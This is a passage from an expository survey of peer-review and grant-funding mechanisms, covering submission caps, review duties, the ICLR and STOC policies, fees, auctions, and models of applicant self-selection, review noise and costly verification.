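Zhang and colleagues propose a different way to use the ranking, which works even for authors who care only about how many of their papers are accepted. In the simplest version, reviewers start with the paper the author ranked first. If the conference accepts it, they review the second, and so on. After the first rejection, the conference rejects all of that author's remaining papers without review.

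Suppose an author has a strong paper with an 80% chance of acceptance and a weaker one with a 40% chance. The author expects 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 1.12 acceptances if the strong paper goes first, and 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.72 if the weaker one does. The chance of getting both accepted is the same either way, but only the first paper is sure to be reviewed. Ranking an outstanding paper last, which could defeat the Isotonic Mechanism, now risks having it rejected unread. The proof that authors do best by ranking honestly requires only that they value an accepted paper at least as much when its quality is higher.

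In the simplest version, one unlucky review can get several good papers rejected. Zhang and colleagues also describe gentler versions. In one, each paper's score determines the probability that the next is reviewed. In another, good scores add to an author's credit, bad scores reduce it, and reviewing stops when the credit runs out. In simulations based on ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2023, this approach cut the number of reviews by about 20% without lowering the total quality of accepted papers.

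Reviewing papers strictly in sequence would take too long, since an author with ten papers might need ten rounds of review. The conference could instead review everything at once and make only the decisions in sequence, but that would save no work. Zhang and colleagues suggest a compromise with two rounds. In the first, each author's higher-ranked papers get two reviews and the rest get one. If both reviews of a paper are negative, the conference rejects it along with everything the author ranked below it. In the second round, the remaining papers get enough reviews to bring each paper's total to four.

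Co-authors create a more serious problem. Zhang and colleagues would assign each paper to one of its authors and use only that person's ranking. First authors may know a paper best, but many have fewer than three submissions, so their rankings would save little work. Choosing the author with the most papers would save more work but could hurt students. If a professor ranks a student's good paper fourth and the third paper fails, the conference may reject the student's paper because of one the student didn't work on.

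The method gives authors a reason to write fewer, better papers. If the author whose papers have 80% and 40% chances of acceptance submits another with a 40% chance, ordinary review adds 0.4 to their expected number of acceptances. Under the simplest sequential rule, the extra paper adds only about 0.13, because both of the others have to be accepted first.

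## Limiting submissions and obliging authors to review

Sequential review would give authors a reason to submit fewer papers. At present they have little reason to do so, because submitting is easy and other people do the reviewing, usually unpaid. Moreno (2026) points out in *Peer Review at Capacity* that researchers earn rewards for writing another manuscript but rarely for spending hours improving someone else's. Reviewers' time is a shared resource that authors can use without giving anything in return, so together they use too much of it.

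AI tools have reduced the effort of writing a paper more than the effort of judging one. Anyone can now produce something that looks like research, but an expert still has to work out whether it is right and matters. The table shows submissions to two machine-learning conferences and to the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science.

| Conference | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
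|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 21,575 | 30,709 | – |
| ICLR | about 12,000 | about 20,000 | about 60,000 |
| STOC | about 800 | about 800 | 1,665 |

Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, estimate that reviewing for NeurIPS 2026 took 184,000 hours of experts' time, or 92 working years, assuming two hours per review. ICLR (2026) reports that 18,054 people reviewed for that year's conference. At the same ratio of reviewers to papers, 60,000 papers would need about 55,000 reviewers.

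### How noisy reviews attract more papers

In both 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same sample of papers. Both times, the second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first had accepted. An author with a rejected paper therefore has good reason to submit it again.

Suppose a weak paper has a 20% chance of acceptance each time it is submitted. Its chance of being accepted within five attempts is 67%. If the author keeps submitting it until it is accepted, it will need an average of five submissions, or 15 reviews at three per submission. A paper with a 60% chance needs an average of only five reviews.

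*A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) models authors who choose between a prestigious conference and a lesser venue that accepts everything. Suppose publishing at the conference is worth twice as much to an author as publishing at the lesser venue, and each round of delay takes 10% off the value of publishing. An author who knows the paper's chances should keep submitting it to the conference if it has more than about a 9% chance of acceptance per round. If the conference is worth four times as much, a 3% chance is enough.

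A conference that accepts every paper scoring above its intended standard will also publish some weaker ones, because authors can resubmit them until they get a lucky score. To keep them out, the conference has to set its acceptance threshold above the quality it wants. Zhang and colleagues call the difference the *resubmission gap*. If the conference chooses its threshold well, authors don't submit weaker papers at all. Every paper they submit is eventually accepted, even though the conference rejects many of them each year.

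This result holds only if authors know how good their papers are. In simulations where they had only a rough idea, the conference had to settle for lower quality or more reviewing. Asking for more than three reviews per paper rarely helped, but better reviews often helped a lot. Passing old reviews on to the next committee also reduced the work, though sometimes only slightly.

*Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2026) adds the supply of reviewers to the problem. In its model, authors submit to an elite journal if their chance of acceptance is greater than the cost of submitting divided by the value of success. They need a chance of more than 20% if success is worth five times the cost, and more than 10% if it is worth ten times the cost.

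When reviews become less accurate, weaker papers have a better chance of acceptance, so more authors submit. Editors must then overload their best reviewers or turn to less qualified ones, which makes reviews even less accurate. Most journals pay reviewers nothing, so they don't attract more by raising pay, as an employer short of staff could. Journals also share reviewers, so each has too little reason to reduce their workload by rejecting weak papers without review. The model explains how peer review could keep getting worse but doesn't measure how much worse it has become.

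### Caps on submissions

The simplest remedy is to limit how many papers an author may submit. CVPR, a computer-vision conference, allows 25 and ICLR allows 20. Outside computing, the public administration journal JPART introduced an annual cap in July 2026.

High caps affect very few people. Xing and Brian (2026), in *Governance Outruns Analysis*, found that 101 of ICLR's 64,648 authors in 2026 had more than 20 papers. Together, they exceeded a cap of 20 papers each by 721 authorships. Even if eliminating each excess authorship had removed a different paper, submissions would have fallen by less than 4%. If these authors had taken their names off the extra papers instead, submissions wouldn't have fallen at all.

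Zhong (2026), in *Position*, suspects that caps mostly have this second effect. One person appeared on 42 submissions to ICLR 2025, but nobody was first author of more than seven. Presumably many of the names on a prolific author's papers could be removed without stopping the work, though Zhong has no direct evidence that this happens.

A much lower cap would save more reviewing time. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated limiting lead authors to their two best papers, assuming that authors judge their own papers more accurately than a reviewer does. The limit cut reviewing hours by 24% but also excluded about 6% of the papers in the top 3%.

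Arbuzov and colleagues would rather change how conferences review. Under their plan, an AI check screens out a fifth of the papers, authors rank short summaries of the rest, and only the top 30% of submissions get full reviews. In their simulation, this takes 3.4 hours per submission instead of six. But this assumes that a reader learns as much from six minutes with a summary as from two hours with the paper. They report that the plan keeps its advantage even if this assumption is badly wrong, but no conference has tried the whole plan.

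### Sharing the quota among co-authors

Most caps count a paper in full against every author, which is hard on people who work in large teams. A student may be unable to submit a paper because the supervisor has reached the limit. Dividing each paper equally among its authors would solve this, but it would reward people for adding names. With a cap of two, someone who put four friends on every paper could submit ten, because each would count as only a fifth of a paper.

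Shah (2026), in *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?*, proposes a compromise called the *harmonic quota*. The organiser chooses *N*₁, the number of papers someone may submit alone, and *N*∞, a ceiling that nobody can exceed however many co-authors they have. Each author starts with a budget of *N*₁, and a paper with *a* authors costs each of them

*N*₁/*N*∞ + (1 − *N*₁/*N*∞)/*H*ₐ, where *H*ₐ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*a*

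Suppose *N*₁ is 2 and *N*∞ is 20. With five authors, *H*ₐ is about 2.28, so the paper counts as 0.1 + 0.9/2.28, or about 0.49, toward each author's limit. The table shows how many papers an author could submit under each rule if all their papers had the same number of authors.

| Authors per paper | Full cost to everyone | Cost divided equally | Harmonic quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
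| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| 20 | 2 | 40 | 5 |

The formula comes from survey research on how people divide credit among co-authors, which suggests that the lead author gets a share of about 1/*H*ₐ. Someone who submits two papers alone earns two units of credit. Adding four names to each paper cuts the lead author's share to 44%. If each paper's count toward the quota were split equally among its five authors, the lead author could submit ten such papers and earn 4.4 units, but the harmonic quota allows only four, worth 1.75.

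Shah proves that adding names cannot raise a lead author's total credit above what they could earn alone. Other authors can gain at most one extra paper's worth of credit this way. Organisers can choose a version that is more generous to large teams, but authors may then gain by adding names.

The proof depends on people dividing the credit among coauthors. If a hiring committee just counts papers, four with padded author lists help a candidate more than two with honest ones. Padding still uses up part of each added author's quota, but people who rarely submit have plenty to spare.

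### Fees, auctions and credits

Conferences can also charge for reviews. IJCAI's *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025) introduced a fee of $100 per submission for IJCAI-ECAI 2026, a large artificial intelligence conference. It waives the fee for "primary" papers, whose authors have no other submissions to the conference. Adding a second paper therefore costs an author $200, since the first loses its exemption. IJCAI spends the money on registration discounts for reviewers.

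The $100 fee comes to less than $17 an hour when spread over three two-hour reviews, so it doesn't cover the cost of reviewing. It is also a large amount for many students, though not for a well-funded laboratory. There seem to be no figures on whether the fee reduced submissions.

An auction could set the price instead. Srinivasan and Morgenstern would have a consortium of conferences create credits that researchers earn by reviewing. Each author bids credits for a review, the highest bidders get the available places, and all of them pay the highest losing bid. Suppose a conference can review two papers and receives these bids:

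| Author | Value of acceptance | Chance of acceptance | Honest bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 60% | 6 |
| Ben | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Carla | 10 | 30% | 3 |
| Dev | 10 | 10% | 1 |

Ann and Ben each pay three credits to submit a paper. If each paper gets three reviews, their six credits cover one credit per review, though a reviewer's payment would depend on a form of peer prediction. The conference reviews only as many papers as it has reviewers for, and authors use their private knowledge of their papers to decide which ones are worth the price.

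Like an auction for grants, this auction favours whoever wants the prize most, so it picks the best papers here only because all four authors value acceptance equally. Charging winners the highest losing bid also works less well when an author has several papers. If Carla's paper were another of Ann's, Ann could cut the price of her better paper from three credits to one by bidding nothing for the other. A full Vickrey–Clarke–Groves calculation would ignore Ann's other bid when setting that price.

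Zhong proposes a looser system of "OpenReview Points". Reviewers might earn one point for an ordinary review, two for an emergency review, and three more for outstanding work. They could spend five points to skip a review duty, 50 to get an extra expert reviewer for a disputed paper, or 100 on free conference registration. Organisers could deduct points for offences too minor to justify rejecting the offender's paper, such as a lazy review.

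The conference would have to decide carefully how many points earn an exemption. If five points exempted a reviewer from a year's six required reviews, people could review every second year, and the conference would have to replace them. It would also have to judge which reviews deserved points. A new information-technology journal already lets authors exchange credits earned by reviewing for publication, but *Paying for Publication with Peer Review* (2026) reports only simulations because the journal had just launched.

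### Making authors review

Most large machine-learning conferences ask authors to review papers in return for submitting their own. Craig Fernandes, James Siderius and Raghav Singal analysed a strict version, *admission control*, in 2025. As Xing and Brian describe it, the organiser rejects the submissions of anyone who doesn't put effort into reviewing. A careless reviewer might save five hours but lose the chance to publish a paper that took months. If the organiser can observe effort, this policy achieves the best total result for everyone.

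Organisers can see that a review is missing but not how carefully someone read the paper. In 2025, CVPR rejected 19 otherwise acceptable papers because they had irresponsible reviewers among their authors. According to Zhong, most of these reviewers had abandoned their duties altogether, which is easy to prove.

Subtler neglect, such as using a banned language model, is harder to catch. In a survey after ICML 2026, 22.5% of reviewers who had agreed to a ban on language models, or had been assigned it, admitted using one (Dudík, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*). The conference's hidden watermarks flagged only about 1% of reviews as machine-written. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since some reviewers may have used a model only for small tasks, but many violations probably went unnoticed.

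Admission control also assumes that everyone who submits can review. ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers for several language-technology conferences, received about 17,000 submissions in May 2026, and 38% came from authors with no available publication record. Since October, its *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) has required each paper to name a qualified person who will review or oversee reviews. That person can support at most two papers and must vouch for their quality. Papers without such a person enter a lottery for the remaining reviewing capacity.

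This rule keeps the amount of reviewing within what the available reviewers can do, however many papers arrive. It favours newcomers who know somebody qualified, because the supporter need not be an author. ACL Rolling Review considered allowing each newcomer one submission without a reviewer, but most authors who submitted papers without a reviewer had submitted only one anyway.

### The ICLR 2027 rules

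ICLR chose to allow that one free submission. Its ICLR 2027 guidelines combine limits on papers with duties to review:

- No author may appear on more than 20 papers.
- Each paper needs a qualified author who registers to review at least three papers. Authors qualify by having published in one of about two dozen venues.
- Teams with no qualified author are exempt from this duty, but each person may appear on only one such paper.
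- Anyone on three or more papers must review at least six.

If authors exceed the limits, ICLR rejects their excess papers at random. The review duties already applied in 2026, so only the limits are new.

Xing and Brian applied the rules to the 19,814 papers submitted in 2026. The average paper had 3.8 reviews and 5.7 authors, so each author's share of the reviewing was about 0.67 reviews per paper. The table compares this share with the reviewing the rules require of an author.

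| Papers | Reviews owed | Share of reviews used | Owed divided by used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.7 | 4.45 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.3 | 2.23 |
| 3 | 6 | 2.0 | 2.97 |
| 20 | 6 | 13.5 | 0.45 |

The first two rows apply only to authors who register as a paper's reviewer. Others with one or two papers owe nothing.

The duty rises to six reviews at the third paper and stays at six up to the twentieth. Xing and Brian predict that some authors will stop at two papers, while others will accept the six reviews and submit everything they have. The effect may be small, because three extra reviews take about six hours and few people would abandon a finished paper to save a day's work. But someone who played a minor part in a third paper might take their name off it.

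If everyone had done only the minimum, required reviews would have totaled 63,879, or 84.2% of the 75,859 that the 2026 papers received, and volunteers would have had to write the rest. The shortfall arises because 81% of authors owed no reviews. Authors with three or more papers aren't responsible for it, since as a group they owed about 24,000 more reviews than they used.

### Adding a qualified co-author

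ICLR limited submissions from teams without a qualified author because about 20% of papers in 2026 had no author on the reviewing committee. The conference rejected a quarter of these papers without review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with a reviewer among their authors. Xing and Brian found that only about 9% of papers lacked a qualified author, so some of the 20% probably had qualified authors who didn't review.

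Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that the limit would block 3.6% of papers, and that newcomers would lead three quarters of those. In their simulation, the blocked papers are about as good as the rest, but the simulation assumes that newcomers are as able as everyone else. ICLR's acceptance figures suggest that the papers blocked in practice would be weaker than the rest.

The limit also makes qualified co-authors valuable. An unqualified author may submit only one paper alone, but up to 20 if a qualified colleague's name is on every paper. Shah's quota would still leave authors a reason to add a colleague's name. In the earlier example, it allows two papers with two authors each. The lead author gets two thirds of the credit for each, or 1.33 units in total, but would get only one unit for the single paper allowed without the colleague. Xing and Brian prove that if a joint paper counts less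 toward a quota than a solo paper, the quota can't prevent such padding of author lists unless the lead author loses nearly all the credit by sharing a paper.

ICLR acknowledges that its rule encourages "gift authorships" and says it is watching for them. The cap also prevents one qualified person from lending their name to more than 20 papers.

### Proposed repairs and early results

Xing and Brian suggest making the review duty proportional to the number of papers an author submits. A qualified author with one paper would owe about one review, and an author with 20 would owe about 18. This rule would have covered all the reviews for the 2026 submissions without a jump in the duty at the third paper.

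They would also let any team submit up to the cap, so a qualified co-author would bring extra duties instead of extra submissions. That would remove the reason to add a name, but might encourage teams to leave off a qualified colleague. Newcomers could also submit 20 papers each without reviewing any, the kind of growth ICLR wants to prevent.

ICLR may reject all of an author's papers if the author is on three or more and fails to finish the reviews. Suppose an author with ten papers has a 5% chance of failing. The expected loss is half a paper, but the author loses either none or all ten, and co-authors who did nothing wrong lose those papers too. In 2026, 899 papers depended on a single qualified author who was on at least three papers. Xing and Brian would instead reduce the author's submission allowance for the following year, although this wouldn't deter someone who didn't plan to submit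 again.

All these calculations apply new rules to papers submitted under old ones. The only outcome known so far is that submissions roughly tripled to 60,000 despite the limits, though they might have risen further without them. ICLR plans to reveal authors' names after announcing its decisions on 9 December 2026. Researchers can then check whether authors avoided submitting a third paper or recruited qualified colleagues.

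### STOC's video requirement

STOC 2027 lets each author submit at most five papers. It also requires authors to give their names and make their submissions public, so they risk embarrassment if their work is careless, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*. The organisers worried that people could use AI to solve an important problem without understanding the solution, and then be unable to answer questions at the conference.

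STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a 20–30 minute video for each paper, in which a visible human author explains the work. STOC treats a paper without a video as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

A fee is the same for every author, but a video that takes an afternoon for an author who understands the paper takes much longer for one who doesn't. Requiring a video should therefore discourage the submissions STOC is most worried about. But it could also penalise good researchers who are poor speakers or are working in a second language.

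STOC expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without its new policies. Its public list has 1,665, about twice the usual number. Submissions to two other theory conferences, SODA and ITCS, grew by 50% and 66% in their latest editions. STOC's grew faster, but its deadline was in November 2026, when AI tools had improved further, so the comparison can't show whether its rules kept many papers away.

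## Who applies for grants, and how budget formulas distort the choice

Conferences have begun to cap submissions, but many funders still rely on the work of applying to deter people with little chance. Adda and Ottaviani (2023), in *Grantmaking, Grading on a Curve, and the Paradox of Relative Evaluation*, cite a survey in which astronomers and psychologists spent an average of 116 hours on a proposal. Whether this work keeps weak projects out depends on how accurately reviewers judge projects.

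### The threshold for applying and the threshold for winning

In Adda and Ottaviani's model, researchers know the merit of their own projects. As in Bergstrom and Gross's model of journals, they apply if their chance of success is at least *c*/*v*, the cost of applying divided by the value of winning. Reviewers see each project's merit with some error, and the funder supports the highest-scoring proposals until the money runs out, so every applicant above a certain score wins. Better projects tend to score higher, so every researcher whose project is above a certain merit applies.

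Suppose 100 researchers have merits that range evenly from 0 to 100, an application costs a tenth of what a grant is worth, and the funder has 20 grants. A score can be wrong by up to 25 points in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely. Let *m* be the lowest merit at which anyone applies and *s* the lowest winning score. A researcher with merit *m* scores between *m* − 25 and *m* + 25, and so wins with probability (*m* + 25 − *s*)/50. This must equal 10%, which gives *s* = *m* + 20. The best researcher's chance is then (125 − *s*)/50, or (105 − *m*)/50. The average applicant's chance lies halfway between these two, so the funder awards all its grants when

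(100 − *m*) × ½ × [0.1 + (105 − *m*)/50] = 20

The solution is *m* = 60 and *s* = 80. Forty people apply, with chances of winning from 10% to 90%, and half of them win.

### Why noisier reviews draw weaker applicants

Now suppose errors can reach 50 points. If the same 40 people applied, the winning score would have to be 100 to keep the weakest applicant's chance at 10%. But the best researcher would then have only a 50% chance, and the 40 applicants would win 12 of the 20 grants. To award the other eight, the funder has to lower the winning score to about 86. This attracts 14 more applicants, with merits as low as 46. The average merit of the winners falls from 85 to 80.

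Adda and Ottaviani prove that noisier reviewing increases applications in general when the budget is fixed. Noise makes winning depend less on merit, so it hurts strong applicants and encourages weak ones. A lottery among borderline proposals would have a similar effect.

### Why more money can mean a lower success rate

A larger budget also attracts weaker applicants, but the success rate may rise or fall. In the first example, raising the number of grants from 20 to 30 increases applications from 40 to about 50, so the success rate rises from 50% to 60%.

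The opposite can happen in a field where a few researchers have far more merit than the rest. Suppose that, out of 1,000 researchers, half have a merit above 2, a tenth above 10 and a hundredth above 100, and errors can again reach 50 points. Adda and Ottaviani's formula for this kind of field implies that 33 grants would attract 100 applicants, while 63 grants would attract 300, so the success rate would fall from 33% to 21%. The 200 newcomers have merits between about 3 and 10, and reviewers can barely tell them apart, so lowering the winning score from 50 to 43 is enough to attract them all.

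Something similar happened at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 2009, when a stimulus law gave it an extra $9 billion for research grants. Applications for the new competitions rose faster than the money, and the success rate fell. That fits the model, though such a well-publicised increase might have attracted extra applicants anyway.

### When the money follows the applications

Funders also have to divide money between fields. If they compared raw scores, each panel could win more money for its own field by marking generously. To avoid this, the European Research Council (ERC) and the main Canadian agencies give each field a share of the budget equal to its share of applications. Many NIH institutes get much the same result by funding the same top percentage of proposals from every panel. Success rates are then equal across fields, which looks fair.

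Ottaviani (2019), in *Resource Allocation across Fields*, works out what happens in a field too small to affect the overall success rate, *p*. If merits and errors are both evenly spread, the share of researchers who apply is

2*σ*(*p* − *c*/*v*)

where *σ* is the distance between the largest positive and negative errors, as a fraction of the range of merit. The table applies this formula to the field of 100 researchers, with a success rate of 50%, and compares it with a fixed budget of 20 grants.

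| Largest error | Applicants, fixed budget | Applicants, fixed success rate | Grants, fixed success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 12.5 points | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 25 points | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| 50 points | 54 | 80 | 40 |

With a fixed budget, perfect reviewing gives the ideal result, because the best 20 researchers apply and all of them win. But if the success rate is fixed instead, perfect reviewing deters everyone from applying. Suppose the rate is 50% and 80 people plan to apply, so there would be 40 grants. The weaker 40 know they will lose, so they stay away. That leaves 40 applicants and only 20 grants, so the weaker 20 drop out too. The process continues until nobody applies and no grants are awarded, even to the best researcher.

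Adda and Ottaviani call this the "paradox of relative evaluation". The field collapses because reviewers know as much as applicants, whereas in George Akerlof's model of the used-car market, trade can collapse because sellers know more than buyers.

A field can shrink or lose all its applicants even when its reviewers make many mistakes, as real reviewers do. In one version of the model, where merit follows an exponential distribution in every field, the field with the noisiest reviews ends up with the whole budget, however small the difference in noise.

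### A reason to keep reviewing vague

In the table, a field gets twice as many grants when its largest error grows from 25 to 50 points, and the extra money comes from other fields. The average merit of its winners falls from 85 to 71, but the total merit of its funded projects rises from about 1,700 to 2,800. People who run a field may therefore gain from choosing careless reviewers, even if they care about the quality of its research.

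Adda and Ottaviani analyse this as a game between two fields that can add noise to their reviewing but can't remove it. If both start with accurate reviews, both add noise until they are equally noisy. The added noise can even improve the total merit of funded research when one field's reviews were originally much more accurate than the other's, because it corrects the lopsided budget. The analysis is theoretical, and their data don't show any field adding noise deliberately.

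They also discuss ways to weaken the incentive. A funder can make budgets respond less strongly to applications, especially in fields with accurate reviewing. It can also have one panel rank proposals from several fields together. Accurate reviewers then have an advantage, because they can justify more extreme scores and only the highest scores win. The NIH ranks each panel's new scores alongside those from its two previous rounds, so a panel that becomes more accurate can place more of its new proposals near the top.

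### The European Research Council's rule change

Adda and Ottaviani tested the theory on the ERC, which used to divide its budget among three domains in fixed shares: about 39% for life sciences, 44% for physical sciences and engineering, and 17% for social sciences and humanities. Panels competed for money only with others in their own domain. After a reform in 2014, all 25 panels competed for one budget. Funding for social science and humanities panels rose by 60%, while funding for life science panels fell by 20%.

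The researchers had no access to the ERC's individual review scores, so they measured noise with 40,156 grades from the Research Council of Norway. They trained a language model on successful ERC proposals and used it to assign about 10,000 Norwegian proposals to the matching ERC panels. They then calculated how often reviewers disagreed. Reviewers agreed most in mathematics and astronomy, and least in history and cultural studies.

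Their regression relates each panel's applications to its noise minus the average noise of the panels it competed with. A panel with one standard deviation more noise had about 0.4 standard deviations more applications, measured by the funding requested, and its share of the budget was also about 0.4 standard deviations higher. With other measures of disagreement, the effect on applications was as high as 0.6 standard deviations.

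Some evidence supports a causal reading. The panels didn't choose when the rule would change, and applications and budgets showed no clear trend beforehand. The results also held across 500 repetitions in which the researchers randomly assigned the Norwegian proposals to panels, using the probabilities from their language model.

However, the test contains much less information than its roughly 850 observations suggest. The regression treats each panel's own noise as constant, so the reform changes only the average noise of the panel's competitors, and that average changes by the same amount for every panel in a domain. The estimate therefore compares just three domains before and after the reform, and anything else that helped the social sciences and humanities after 2014 could be mistaken for an effect of noise.

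The new formula itself could explain the shift. If those subjects had been receiving less money per application than the others, equal success rates would have raised their share even if all fields were equally noisy. The changes for individual panels are also mixed. History and cultural studies gained, as the theory predicts. But the panel for environmental studies, geography and demography also gained, while the panel for economics, finance and management, which had about as much disagreement, did not. The evidence fits the theory, but it doesn't establish how much of the shift was due to noise.

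### Banning rejected applicants for a while

A funder can also discourage weak applications by adding a penalty for rejection. Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser (2024), in *Designing Scientific Grants*, give the example of the ERC's Starting and Consolidator Grants, where applicants who fail at an early stage may not apply for the same grant for two years.

*Temporary exclusion in repeated contests* (Azrieli, 2024) models a one-round ban on all rejected applicants. Suppose a researcher gains 100 if their application wins and loses 10 if it fails. Without a ban, they should apply if their chance of winning is above 10/110, or 9%. If the ban also means missing an opportunity worth 20 in the next round, the threshold rises to 30/130, or 23%.

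The ban keeps working when grants become more valuable. If winning is worth 200, the lost opportunity is worth 40, so the researcher still needs a 20% chance of winning to justify applying. Without the ban, 5% would be enough. A fixed application fee would matter less as the prize grew.

But a ban also removes competitors, which encourages people with weak ideas to apply. Azrieli proves that the deterrent effect is stronger if a grant is valuable enough. In that case:

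- Researchers as a group gain, because they win the same number of grants with fewer failed applications.
- The funder has fewer proposals to review and no longer supports the weakest ones.
- Middling ideas win more often.
- Outstanding ideas win less of the money, because some of the people who have them are serving a ban.

A funder that mainly wants to avoid wasting money may therefore like the ban, while one looking for rare breakthroughs may not. If grants are less valuable, the ban can instead attract weaker applications and make the winners worse overall.

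A ban on rejected applicants stops deterring weak applications if it is too long. Suppose a funder can support 10% of researchers in each round and bans rejected applicants for nine rounds. If everyone eligible applied, only 19% of researchers would be eligible, and more than half of them would win, so even a poor idea would be worth submitting. As the ban gets longer, almost every eligible researcher applies and wins, and the funder might as well choose at random. In one of Azrieli's examples, a ban of five rounds keeps out more weak ideas than a ban of one, but a ban of 50 keeps out fewer.

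A ban also makes researchers who usually have better ideas more cautious, because they lose more when they can't apply. A strong researcher may hold back an idea that a weaker one would submit.

Azrieli assumes that researchers have a new idea each round, unrelated to the last, and can't resubmit old ones. The model therefore leaves out the ERC's stated reason for its ban, which is to give applicants time to develop a stronger proposal.

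### Setting a tougher standard than the funder wants

Researchers may also respond to a standard by improving their projects. Augias and Perez-Richet (2023), in *Non-Market Allocation Mechanisms*, study how a funder should choose its standard when researchers can do this.

Suppose a funder would gain from any project with a merit above 50, and researchers are willing to add up to 10 points to win a grant. If the pass mark is 50, those who start between 40 and 50 improve to exactly 50, and the funder gains nothing by supporting them. If the pass mark is 55, those who start between 45 and 55 improve to 55, and the funder gains from every one of them. Researchers who start between 40 and 45 give up, but the funder loses nothing, because with a pass mark of 50 their projects would have been worth only what they cost.

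The funder has to stick to its pass mark. A researcher who starts at 52 has no reason to improve if they expect the funder to relent. One solution is for reviewers to report only that a project has failed, not by how much, so that the funder can't pick out the near misses.

Augias and Perez-Richet prove that a strict pass mark is better for the funder than any rule that uses chance. A rule that made success more likely as merit rose would encourage the best researchers to improve further. But it would also reject some people who had already done the work, and discourage others from trying. In their model, this loss is always at least as large as the gain.

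The funder gains from the tougher standard. Researchers who start just below it have to do more work, and those further below lose their chance of a grant. If improvement becomes harder, the best pass mark falls, which helps researchers who start close to it but hurts the funder and those who start further away. A pass mark is still the best rule if the budget is limited, or if the funder also counts researchers' welfare, though counting it lowers the mark.

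The proof assumes that projects become rarer as merit rises above the level the funder wants, and that the cost of improvement rises with the square of the points added. It also assumes that the funder measures final merit exactly and that applicants improve the project itself. If they can only make it look better, a tougher standard may produce little except more polished proposals. Augias and Perez-Richet point to related models in which applicants can fake their quality and the best rules do use chance.

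## Lotteries and selective checks in grant funding

A strict pass mark works well if applicants respond by improving their projects, but some funders leave part of the decision to chance. Under *partial randomisation*, reviewers decide which proposals are good enough, and a lottery picks winners from some or all of them. According to *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), most funders that do this, including the European Research Council, the British Academy and the Volkswagen Foundation, give every proposal above a minimum standard the same chance. Economists' two main arguments for using chance are that checking applicants' claims is expensive and that competing for grants wastes researchers' time.

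### Checking only the highest claim

Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla want the same grant. Each knows their own project's merit, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The funder can discover a project's merit only through a thorough review, which costs as much as 0.08 points of merit are worth to it. If it reviews all three, it always finds the best project, which has an average merit of 0.75, but the reviews cost 0.24, leaving 0.51. It does better by asking each applicant to state their project's merit and reviewing only the project with the highest claim. Nobody can win with a false claim, so the best project still wins, and the funder is left with 0.67.

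Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, proved that the following rule is the best available:

1. The funder names one applicant as the favourite. If all three look equally promising beforehand, it can draw the favourite by lot.
2. All three state their merit.
3. If both of the others claim less than 0.4, the favourite gets the grant without a review.
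4. Otherwise, the funder reviews whoever made the highest claim, who gets the grant if the claim is true.

To see where the 0.4 comes from, suppose Ann is the favourite and the higher of the other two claims is *x*. Giving Ann the grant without a review yields 0.5 on average. Reviewing the highest claim yields the larger of Ann's merit and *x*, less 0.08 for the review, which averages (1 + *x*²)/2 − 0.08. The review is therefore worthwhile if *x*²/2 is more than 0.08, which means *x* is more than 0.4.

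Nobody can gain by lying. If Ben's merit is 0.3, an honest claim loses, and a claim of 0.9 also loses because the review shows it to be false. If his merit is 0.7, an honest claim wins whenever it is the highest, and any other claim would fail the review. Ann's chance of winning without a review depends only on what Ben and Carla claim. If either of them claims more than 0.4, her claim is treated the same way as theirs.

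Under this rule the funder gets 0.676 on average, barely more than the 0.67 from always reviewing the highest claim. The favourite wins without a review 16% of the time with three applicants, but only about once in 4,000 times with ten, because one of the others almost always has a project above 0.4. Chance matters more as the cost of a review rises. At a cost of 0.32 the threshold rises to 0.8, and at 0.5 or more the funder should never review anyone.

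The argument for a lottery also depends on the applicants looking alike to the funder. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that if they don't, the funder should favour whoever has better or more predictable prospects, or is harder to check. The funder could then favour the same established laboratory in every round.

A bigger problem is that the rule needs reviewers to catch every false claim. Ben, with a merit of 0.3, loses nothing by claiming 0.9, so he would do it if reviewers missed even a few false claims. Carnehl and colleagues describe a variant in which the funder draws lots among all the applicants if nobody's claim reaches the threshold. It needs slightly more reviews, but gives Ben something to lose. With a threshold of 0.4, an honest claim gives him about a 5% chance of the grant, so he will be honest if reviewers catch more than about 95% of false claims. The disagreement among reviewers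 in the Volkswagen trial suggests that real reviews are much less reliable than that.

### Appeals, and checks after the award

Funders often have a cheap but unreliable first impression of a proposal, perhaps from a quick screening. Kattwinkel and Knoepfle (2019), in *Costless Information and Costly Verification*, work out how to combine that impression with a costly review when there is only one applicant. The funder should award the grant if the first impression is good enough, and otherwise reject the proposal but allow an appeal, which always leads to a full review. If the grant costs the funder the equivalent of 50 points of merit and the review costs 10, an appeal should succeed only if the project's merit is at least 60, so applicants who know their project is below 60 have no reason to appeal.

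The funder can tell applicants their first score without losing anything, even though secrecy seems to reduce the number of reviews needed. Kattwinkel and Knoepfle use a court as an example. Suppose half of all defendants are guilty, and the evidence points the right way two thirds of the time. The judge wants to acquit all the innocent and, to hold fewer trials, will also acquit half of the guilty.

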